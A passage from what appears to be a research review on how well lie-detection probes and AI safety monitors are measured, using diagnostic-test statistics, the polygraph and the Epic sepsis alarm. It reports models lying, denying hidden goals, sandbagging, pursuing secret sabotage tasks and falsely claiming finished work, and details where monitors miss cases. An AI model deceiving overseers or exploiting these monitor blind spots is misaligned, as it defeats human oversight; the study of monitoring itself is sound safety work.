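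Role-play causes similar trouble, because a model that says false things in character may not be deceiving anyone, just as an actor isn't deceiving the audience. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most probably write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

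A prompt may also change what the model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and assume that it carries over to another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. They had no such difficulty when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

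### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that all of them help but none is enough.

Researchers can set aside intent and look only for statements that the model believes are false. They still have to judge what the model believes, such as whether it is stating a known falsehood when it writes fiction or gives a wrong answer it was trained to give.

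Studies can also take the labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it should deny something it knows, there is little doubt that its denial is a lie. But this method labels every lie without such a passage as honest, so the study can't show whether a detector picks up deception or only written reasoning about deception. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning, by choice or because they no longer need to.

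Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. But training acts on what the model says, and it is as hard to tell whether this model also holds the belief as it is for any other model.

Studying agents at work lets researchers check whether an agent's actions contradict its words. But realistic tasks allow many more innocent explanations for apparent deception, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

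Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that, without labelled cases of strategic deception, nobody could tell whether this had worked, though they don't predict that it will fail.

### Models trained to lie

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One earlier organism was meant to believe that the user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. On new questions where gender mattered, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

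Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms of their own and used the models' written reasoning to determine when they were lying. They kept a lie only if the reasoning clearly showed the contrary belief, as when a model reasoned that it knew the user was female and then told the user it had no information. To test whether the belief extended beyond the training examples, they gave the organisms tasks such as French translations in which word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The organisms showed the intended belief in 60% or 78% of such cases, depending on the base model.

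Three detectors that read activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had been prompted to lie. On the trained model organisms, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. The thresholds account for part of the drop. The Apollo probe, a published design from 2025, had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on the organisms but an AUROC of 0.75. Its scores therefore still helped distinguish deceptive from honest answers, but its threshold, which was set on ordinary chatbot answers, separated them poorly.

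A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did much better, at 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is partly because they had used the reasoning to choose the cases. This form of the incorporation bias described in the previous section is difficult to remove, because a lie can enter the test set only after someone has detected it by another method. A cancer study would have the same problem if it could include only tumours that showed up on an existing scan.

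### Probes that learn something else

Like jailbreak probes, a deception probe can learn shortcuts, even when its labels are perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The experimenter sets the bit, so nobody has to judge what is true.

A company that wants to train a truth probe will mostly have examples of its model behaving well, which here means conversations with allies. In all of those, the secret bit and the answer that the game calls for are the same, so the training labels can't determine which of the two the probe has learned. With a rival they are opposites. Whatever scores the probe gives to conversations with rivals, it follows that

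$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{secret bit}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit in conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked the bit's two values almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The bit was still easy to read, but someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

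Reversing the first probe's output would have made it nearly perfect, but only a person with labelled lies would know to reverse it. Fitting a probe on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled lies, and a company watching for its model's first deception has none. The game is also very artificial. The answers are single characters, and since the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt instead of anything like a belief. That probe also had about twice as many training examples.

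The same confusion appears in more realistic tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B sums and told it, for example, to put the answer in square brackets. They then supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the published probes they tried scored below chance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39, because the probes tended to rate the wrong answer that followed the instruction as the honest one.

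Their main dataset has 8,916 answers from three models, given either as the ordinary assistant or in character, for example as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. To establish the truth, they asked the ordinary assistant each question five times and kept the questions where it agreed with the facts. They counted an answer that contradicted the truth as a lie, even in character, because a false statement can harm the user whatever the model's reason for it. This settles by definition the question about role-play that Smith and colleagues leave open.

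Cooney and colleagues designed a probe that reads a model's activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?" It initially scored an AUROC of 0.90, but in that test every false answer came with a character prompt and every true answer with the ordinary one. When von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer under the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.33. Their own probe, trained partly on examples in which the instructions require a false answer, scored 0.98. They don't claim to have found every such confound. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all their tests for particular confounds but only 0.17 on the character test.

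The risk is greatest when researchers obtain lies by instructing the model to lie, because the instruction then predicts the label. This practice is still common. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on replies generated under system prompts that either ask for the truth or tell the model to deceive.

### One probe or several

If deception takes many forms inside a model, a company might do better with a separate probe for each. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false factual statements paired with an honest or a deceptive instruction. They varied the wording of the instruction to target 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They then tested the probes on Gemma 2 9B with ten existing datasets, using the labels that came with the datasets. One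 of these, MASK, compares what the model says under pressure with what it says without pressure, which assumes that the model's belief is the same in both cases.

The default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its score on that same dataset. They call it a ceiling, although their experiments with synthetic data suggest that a company could reach it if it knew in advance what kind of deception to expect. On one part of MASK, the default probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance, and a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697, which is still poor.

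A company that doesn't know what kind of deception to expect would have to run several probes and accept the false alarms of each. Ten probes that each flag 1% of honest exchanges could together flag up to 10% of them.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took the opposite approach and trained a single probe on far more data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Performance was still improving when they had used all the training data. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same models and lies, so it is unclear whether enough varied data makes separate probes unnecessary.

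### The FIBS probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods and do not try to detect intent. They treat a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it (for example, a tool has just returned the fact), if the model says it reliably when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if its training required it to learn the fact. Nearly all of FIBS relies on what the conversation establishes. Many of the transcripts take an existing true or false answer, add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and end with "Yes" or "No". The transcript alone then determines which reply is false, so the labels work for any competent model. An audit with Claude Fable 5 estimated the labelling error rate at 0.74%, but it could only check the transcripts against the definition, not what any model believed.

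One way to monitor an agent with a probe is to pause after each step and ask whether the agent has done anything that the user didn't ask for, then insert the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compare the probe's scores. This method was tested in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and coding tasks in which some agents also had a secret instruction to carry out a harmful side task. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled which steps served the side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold, with false positives at 1% of steps, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

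The comparison is somewhat uneven. The text monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas the probe read the activations of a model that had received the secret instruction. But the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the instruction, because steps taken before the side task began counted as harmless.

The researchers also tested denials of hidden goals, using seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for a model trained to underperform at maths. These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but the test probably left out the hardest cases, because it included only lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't. The probe also did no better than a simple baseline, which asked the model whether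 it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. The baseline's median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

The probe's failures are harder to interpret. The researchers' own model organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with free-tier customers. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and 2% of those to free-tier customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the persona it adopts for free-tier customers "believes" it has no hidden goal. They think the maths organism, too, may not have believed it was underperforming. The probe's AUROC on that organism rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

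Both explanations are plausible, and other evidence supports the second. But if researchers can treat a probe's miss as a sign that the model wasn't lying, no miss can count against the probe. Blinding the labelers to the probe's score would prevent this.

### Tokens, turns and tasks

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared what agents reported with what they did, which avoids the question of what the agents believed. They put the agents under pressure in 477 simulated everyday tasks, for example by corrupting a file or sending a conflicting order. One agent couldn't forward an email with a return label, so it wrote a text file with the same name, sent that instead, and told the user the label was on its way. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each run three times against the record of what the agent had seen and done by that point, and a judgment of deception did not imply intent.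 The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers then replayed transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations, using the judge's labels. The probes had no access to Gemini's activations as it wrote the false report, so they can detect signs of a false report in the text but not what Gemini believed. The judge labelled both the training and the test data, so incorporation bias may inflate the results.

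The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flags 5% of neutral turns, it caught all 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 (56.8%) at a 2% threshold and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. With only 37 deceptive runs, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity at the 2% threshold runs from about 41% to 71%. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee good sensitivity at a strict threshold.

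These figures also mix two units. Zhang and colleagues counted sensitivity per run and false positives per turn, and a run had 16 turns on average. A deceptive run counts as caught if the probe fires anywhere in it, so it has many chances to be caught, some of them by accident. An honest run has just as many chances to raise a false alarm, but the 2% refers to only one turn. If turns were independent, a false positive rate of $f$ per turn would flag an honest task of $n$ turns with probability

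$$1-(1-f)^n$$

| False positives per turn | 16 turns | 30 turns | 60 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 26% | 45% |
| 2% | 28% | 45% | 70% |
| 5% | 56% | 79% | 95% |

At a false-positive rate of 2% per turn, the probe would flag about 45% of honest 30-turn tasks. To flag only 1%, it would need a rate of about 0.03% per turn.

Turns in the same task aren't independent. If one turn looks suspicious because of the task's subject, the next probably will too. So a 2% false alarm rate per turn could mean that anywhere from 2% to 60% of honest 30-turn tasks get flagged. The rate is 2% if all the false alarms fall in the same few tasks, and 60% if no task gets more than one.

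For this probe, the AUROC narrows the range. Let $F$ be the share of honest runs flagged at the 2% threshold. Any stricter threshold catches at most 56.8% of the deceptive runs, so over that part of the curve at least 43.2% of the area is missing. The total missing area is only 0.021, which means that

$$0.432\,F \le 0.021, \qquad F \le 4.9\%$$

This assumes that the AUROC refers to whole runs, as the counts of 37 deceptive and 295 honest cases suggest. The false alarms must then have been heavily clustered, unless the neutral turns used to set the threshold differed from those in the honest runs. If false alarms had been independent across turns, about 28% of honest runs would have been flagged. A study could report both rates per task so that readers don't have to work this out.

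The same problem can arise with smaller units. The Apollo probe's developers reported at least 96% sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold so that 1% of *tokens* in ordinary answers scored above it, although the probe's verdict depended on the average score over a whole answer. When they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers scored above it, sensitivity on the role-play dataset fell to 73.2%.

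The right unit for measuring false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag pauses the agent for a quick second check, the rate per step determines how much extra work the false alarms create. If it sends the whole task to a human reviewer, the rate per task matters more. If it leads to a ban, the relevant rate is per user over months of use.

### The polygraph

The polygraph is an earlier attempt to detect lies from internal signals. It records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using polygraphs to screen government employees. The council's committee considered the polygraph closely analogous to a clinical diagnostic test and evaluated it the same way.

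Most of the evidence came from mock crimes, in which volunteers, often students, carried out a pretend theft or something similar and then denied it. Across 52 laboratory datasets, the median accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.86. The committee accepted only seven datasets from real investigations, and their median was 0.89.

The National Research Council committee argued that the two figures, though they agreed, were probably both too high. In the laboratory studies, the crime was recent and clear-cut, the examiners were unusually skilled, and little depended on the result. Studies of real investigations often relied on a confession to establish the truth. Cases without a confession or apparently definitive evidence were left out, which is verification bias, and a failed polygraph test could prompt the confession later used to confirm its result, which is incorporation bias.

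Screening is even harder than investigating a particular event, because a screener asks whether the employee has *ever* revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Employees may be unsure whether something they did counts, so they may not know whether their own answer is true. The committee found only one field study of accuracy in actual screening, and it was flawed.

The committee illustrated screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports.

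| Threshold | Spies caught | Loyal employees flagged | Flags that are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight spies. Passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% of employees correctly.

A model that lies because a researcher told it to is much like a student in a mock-crime polygraph study. The experimenter knows exactly what happened, and the lie serves no purpose of the model's own. Both tests can also respond to things other than lying. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same bodily response as lying, and a model that disobeys an instruction about brackets can get the same probe score as one that states a falsehood.

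Probes do have more room to improve than polygraphs. The committee expected only modest gains from better polygraph technique because the bodily signals are inherently ambiguous. Researchers can read far more of a model's internal state than a polygraph reads of a person's, and they can rerun the same model thousands of times with one detail changed.

The committee also noted that when doctors screen for rare conditions with an imperfect test, they usually have a more accurate test to follow up a positive result. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the committee advised that if agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to action against the employee. Whether a more accurate check exists for an AI monitor depends on what the model is lying about. If a probe flags an agent's report that it has sent an email, someone can check the log, but there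 may be nothing to check if the probe flags a model's denial that it has a hidden goal.

### Whether detecting known falsehoods is enough

Many developers would reply that they don't need to know what a model intends. An agent that falsely says it ran the tests misleads the user whether or not it intended to, and a monitor that catches the false report is useful in both cases. Known falsehoods are also much easier to produce in quantity than strategic deception, which is why FIBS could be so large.

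This reply is largely right for agents that report on their own work. The log records what the agent did and which results it received, so researchers can label a false report without a theory of the model's mind. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. Under the weak hope, a probe can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general.

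The reply works less well when the agent misleads without saying anything false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once made the additions a user had requested to a Spotify playlist, abandoned the requested removals, and reported only the additions. Across the nine models in *AgentDecept*, 71 of the 414 deceptive runs that the judge could classify involved concealment or evasive wording instead of a false claim. A monitor that detects only false statements would miss them. Asking the agent directly whether it did everything on the list could turn the omission into a false statement, which is how the FIBS probes work, but the question has to be the right one. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to use a more specific question for the long tasks in BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, because their vaguer ones raised too many false alarms.

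Fiction causes false positives. A detector of known falsehoods could reasonably flag every novel, every practice debate and every reply to a customer who asks for a flat-earther's point of view. A company could exclude such requests, but then a model that treats a real situation as a story could also escape detection.

The reply fails for the main use Smith and colleagues have in mind, which is telling a developer whether a capable model is concealing its goals. The developer cannot check a statement such as "this model has no intention of escaping its developer's control" against a log, so the evidence has to come from what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming a less than 5% probability that a model believes it has such a goal, and they judge that current detectors are far from able to support that claim.

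## Measurements on real user traffic

In most of the studies so far, somebody chose or wrote the exchanges that the monitor read. Medical researchers put more trust in a consecutive series, which avoids this selection by enrolling every eligible patient who comes to a clinic during a set period. Each patient gets both the new test and the reference standard, and the researchers compare the results. Easy, borderline and confusing cases then appear in the proportions that doctors see in practice. Unlike a case-control study, a consecutive series also measures prevalence and positive predictive value.

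### The Epic sepsis alarm

Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, offers an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals installed the alarm.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays, about 7%, and the model's AUROC was only 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the alarm went off in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. When it went off, the patient had sepsis 12% of the time. The researchers could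 count the missed cases because they applied the same definition of sepsis to every patient's records, whether or not the alarm had gone off.

Michigan could check Epic's figures because it had its own patients and records. Outsiders can rarely do this for an AI monitor, since the company that built the monitor usually owns the traffic. Business customers are an exception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for misaligned behaviour that can send alerts to a customer's security team. A customer that also keeps its agents' logs could have staff read a random sample of them and count the cases the monitor missed.

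### Shadow deployment

The nearest thing to a consecutive series for a monitor is a shadow deployment, in which the company runs the monitor on live traffic and records its flags but doesn't let it act on them. Letting it act would spoil the measurement. A blocked answer stops halfway, so nobody can tell whether the rest would have been harmful, and a user who gets a refusal may reword the request or leave. (The drawback is that attackers get no feedback from a silent monitor, so they have no reason to adapt to it.)

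Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, whereas Anthropic's original system had refused 0.38%. Three other designs had these production rates: 0.073% for a newer build of the original design, 0.038% for a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, and 0.036% for a cascade of two such classifiers. The final system flagged a larger share of queries than the single classifier or the earlier cascade, but it uses about an eighth of that cascade's compute and did better against human attackers, which a different kind of test measures.

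Live traffic is worth measuring because two monitors matched on a public dataset can differ in use, as the older figures show. The researchers had set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one system flagged 0.073%, nearly twice the other's 0.038%.

### What a flag rate reveals

A shadow deployment without labels is only half of a consecutive series. Cunningham and colleagues report how many exchanges their system flagged, not how many of the flags were right. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $\pi$, the flag rate is

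$$F = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

With a flag rate of 0.05%, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%, even if every flag were wrong, so the specificity is at least 99.95%. Somebody who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would get a wrongful refusal at most about once in 100 days, on average. A benchmark of ordinary size couldn't establish this, because a monitor with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, six times as high. Scientists may get more than their share of the false alarms, though. In a separate comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their fine-tuned classifiers did.

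The flag rate is almost no help in estimating how many harmful exchanges a monitor misses. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a million exchanges contain 10 harmful ones. A monitor with a 0.05% flag rate raises 500 flags on that traffic, which could include all 10 or none of them.

| Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 490 | 2.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 491 | 1.8% |
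| 5 of 10 | 495 | 1.0% |
| 0 of 10 | 500 | 0% |

All four monitors, including the useless one, have the same flag rate. Better detection can't raise the predictive value much here, because 10 harmful exchanges can make up at most 2% of 500 flags. Refusing 491 harmless requests in a million to stop 9 harmful ones may be worthwhile if the harm is a chemical weapon, but banning 491 innocent users to remove 9 guilty ones is much harder to defend.

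The same reasoning applies to the fall in the flag rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, which is 3,300 fewer flags per million exchanges. If only 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, at least 3,290 of the removed flags were false alarms. Users are clearly better off without those, but the other 10 removed flags could have been on all 10 harmful exchanges.

### Flag rates for two guarded models

Flag rates are also an unreliable way to compare two guarded models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 stored coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last turn for each conversation, with a language model simulating the tools. A monitor then graded these turns for misaligned behaviour. It gave 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's a severity of 3 or higher, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking.

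That difference is too large to be chance. It could mean that Astra misbehaves half as often, or that the monitor catches half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour. The second explanation is plausible because the monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Other tests suggest that much of the improvement is real. In simulated office work, for instance, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. But the flag counts alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Someone would also have to read a random sample of unflagged turns from each model and compare how often the monitor missed misbehaviour.

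The simulation also differed slightly from real traffic. When another model had to pick the original from a pair of runs, it picked Astra's rerun 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

### How rare harmful exchanges are

The prevalence of one in 100,000 used above is an assumption, and the true prevalence depends heavily on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimates that roughly 8% of real user queries are malicious, based on two public collections of chatbot conversations. That estimate can't apply to Anthropic's monitors, which check only for help with weapons of mass destruction. If 8% of production exchanges involved such help, a system that flags 0.073% of exchanges would miss at least 99% of the cases.

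*PreAct-Bench* tests whether a monitor can predict an agent's unethical actions from its earlier, innocent-looking steps. It reports each monitor's precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. Gemma 3 27B missed 14% of the unethical plans and had a precision of 35%, which implies a false positive rate of about 14%. With the same error rates, its precision at 1% prevalence would be 6%. The 8% describes users' queries, and *PreAct-Bench* uses it only as a stand-in for how often agents misbehave, so the precision at 1% prevalence may be closer to reality.

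GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical plans but had a precision of 100%. Its precision would stay at 100% at any prevalence only if its false positive rate were exactly zero, and the benchmark has at most 1,000 harmless plans, too few to rule out a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, GPT-5.4's precision would be 95% if 8% of plans were unethical, but only 19% if one in 1,000 were.

### OpenAI's classifier table

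OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives accuracy figures for both stages of a working monitoring system. A fast topical classifier identifies conversations about biology. A reasoning monitor, which is a language model, then assesses whether the content of those conversations would help someone make a biological weapon or do other dangerous work.

| Stage | Recall | Precision | Test set |
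|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | Conversations that represent production traffic, with synthetic labels |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | Deliberately hard conversations, with labels from biology experts |

It would be natural to read the last row as saying that about two-thirds of the reasoning monitor's flags are right. That holds for the test set only. OpenAI filled it with jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Precision depends on how many of the test conversations were harmful, which the card doesn't give. Without that number, the specificity can't be worked out either:

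$$1-Sp = Se\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

Here $\pi$ is the harmful share of the test set. The table below shows the specificity given by this formula for three possible values of $\pi$. It also shows what the precision would be if one in 1,000 of the biology conversations that reach the monitor in real use were harmful.

| Harmful share of the test set | Implied specificity | Precision in use |
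|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 95% | 1.6% |

All three rows fit the published recall and precision equally well, but the values in the last column vary eightfold. Even the correct row would probably be too pessimistic, because borderline biology questions raise more false alarms than ordinary ones, such as a student asking about cell division. The published recall may also be too low, since some of the attacks were included in the test because a previous monitor had failed on them.

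The topical classifier's precision is closer to what OpenAI would see in use, because its test set resembles production traffic. But its target condition is biology, not harm. If 50,000 of a million conversations concern biology and 50 of those are harmful, a classifier with a recall of 0.960 would miss 2,000 of the biology conversations, and all 50 harmful ones could be among them. It would probably miss harmful conversations more often than other biology conversations, since someone hiding a request about a pathogen may well avoid biological vocabulary.

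The newer system cards don't fill this gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, describes a cascade of the same design for cybersecurity but doesn't report its recall or precision. For Astra, OpenAI tested the two stages together, so nobody has to guess how their errors combine. The test examples are again hard ones: borderline cases from production traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators especially wanted to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hadn't turned up in production. Testing on hard examples is a sensible way to find weaknesses and compare versions of a monitor, but it can't show what share of flags on real traffic are correct. OpenAI could estimate that share by having experts grade a random sample of those flags.

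### Verification bias

A company that grades only flagged exchanges introduces verification bias into its estimate of sensitivity. The same bias occurs in testing for heart disease. A patient with an abnormal exercise test is likely to have an angiogram, which shows whether the arteries are narrowed, while most patients with a normal test don't have one. If a researcher studies only the patients who had angiograms, the exercise test seems to miss very few people with narrowed arteries, because most of the people it missed never had an angiogram.

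For example, a monitor might read 1,000,000 exchanges and flag 1,000. Reviewers read all the flagged exchanges and find that 200 are harmful. They also read a random sample of 2,000 unflagged exchanges and find one harmful. If they pool the two sets, they count 201 harmful exchanges, of which the monitor caught 200, for an apparent sensitivity of 99.5%.

But the 2,000 stand for 999,000 exchanges. One harmful exchange in 2,000 suggests about 500 in the whole unflagged group, so the monitor caught about 200 of 700, or 29%. Begg and Greenes published the general form of this correction in 1983. With $T^+$ for a flag, $T^-$ for no flag and $D$ for a harmful exchange,

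$$Se = \frac{P(D\mid T^+)\,P(T^+)}{P(D\mid T^+)\,P(T^+) + P(D\mid T^-)\,P(T^-)}$$

which here is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.001}{0.2 \times 0.001 + 0.0005 \times 0.999} \approx 29\%$$

The correction moves the specificity in the opposite direction, from 71% to 99.9%. The 71% comes from the pooled sample, which has 800 false alarms and 1,999 harmless exchanges that the monitor did not flag.

The formula assumes that the unflagged exchanges people read are representative of all unflagged exchanges. This assumption fails if reviewers read only the exchanges that users complained about. It may also fail if reviewers cannot read some of the traffic. For example, OpenAI has agreements with some customers to retain none of their data, so it cannot sample their exchanges afterwards.

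A larger problem is that the estimate rests on one harmful exchange. The 95% confidence interval for one in 2,000 runs from about 0.001% to 0.28%, so the monitor could have missed anywhere from 13 to 2,800 harmful exchanges, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 94% down to 7%. Even if the sample had contained no harmful exchanges, the monitor could still have missed about 1,500 and caught only 12%.

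If reviewers try to save effort by reading mostly exchanges that nearly triggered a flag, they learn too little about the low-scoring exchanges, where the most successful attacks would be. Suppose they take 1,500 of their 2,000 from the 10,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores and find 60 harmful, then take 500 from the other 989,000 and find none. The first sample gives a decent estimate of the harmful near misses, about 400. But finding none in 500 is compatible with almost 6,000 harmful exchanges in the low-scoring group, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 3% to 33%.

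A better use of the same effort is to have a language model grade a much larger random sample and have people check only what it marks as harmful. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and grades 200,000 unflagged exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It marks 90 of the harmful exchanges and about 2,000 harmless ones. People then read about 2,090 exchanges, barely more than before, but find 90 harmful ones instead of one. After correcting for the 10% of harmful exchanges that the grader missed, the monitor's estimated sensitivity is again 29%, with a range of roughly 25% to 33%.

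Dividing by 0.9 works only if the grader catches 90% of the harmful exchanges *that the monitor missed*. Both are language models, so the grader may miss the same exchanges. If it caught only 30% of them, there would be about three times as many misses as the reviewers had found, and the correction would leave most of them uncounted.

### A judge that caught one defect in five

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, avoided verification bias by having people review every conversation, including those that had passed the automatic check. They studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent was a working product, but a program generated the test conversations. The defects concerned quality more than safety. Typically, an order went through without a clear confirmation or failed to go through after one.

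In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. Pooled over all batches, it caught about 18% of the recurring problems. The numbers are small, so the true share could be considerably higher or lower. The program also generated an unusually large number of difficult conversations, such as cancelled orders and complicated diets.

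The misses happened because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and ignored notes from the language model that judged the conversations. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but it could score them only for understanding the customer's intent, sounding like the brand and personalising the service. It filed 113 of 114 notes about confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice, which had no effect on the check. A company that measured only its judge's accuracy could easily miss this fault, whereas testing the whole system on unselected conversations would reveal it. Connecting the notes to the check would only partly solve the problem. If every note counted as a failure, 57% of conversations would fail, and nobody has measured how many of the notes were right.

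The batch with no flags also shows a limit of the Rogan-Gladen correction from the section on labels. When a check flags nothing, the formula returns zero or a negative number whatever the true defect rate, so only human review could have found the 23 defects in this batch.

Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations separately. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both found. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations they can't fully count. If the two readers' misses were unrelated and all their findings were correct, there were about $15 \times 9 / 8 \approx 17$ defective conversations, so the second reader found only about half of them. A company that reads a sample of unflagged exchanges could have two people read each one and make the same calculation.

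### Cascades as serial tests

Most production monitors are cascades, which doctors would call serial tests. If both tests must be positive, the sequence has

$$Se = Se_1\,Se_2 + c_D, \qquad 1-Sp = (1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2) + c_N$$

The covariances $c_D$ and $c_N$ measure how much the two tests tend to flag the same harmful exchanges and the same harmless ones, respectively. Both are zero if the tests err independently.

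As the first section explained, shared false alarms (a positive $c_N$) make a cascade worse, but shared misses (a positive $c_D$) make it better. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90%. If their misses never coincide, the cascade loses 5% of attacks at the first stage and 10% at the second, so it catches 85%. If the second stage would have missed everything the first one missed, the cascade loses only 10% and catches 90%. The effect reverses when a flag from either monitor is enough to raise an alarm.

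| Rule | An attack escapes if | Shared misses | Shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | Either monitor misses it | Help | Hurt |
| Either may flag | Both monitors miss it | Hurt | Help |

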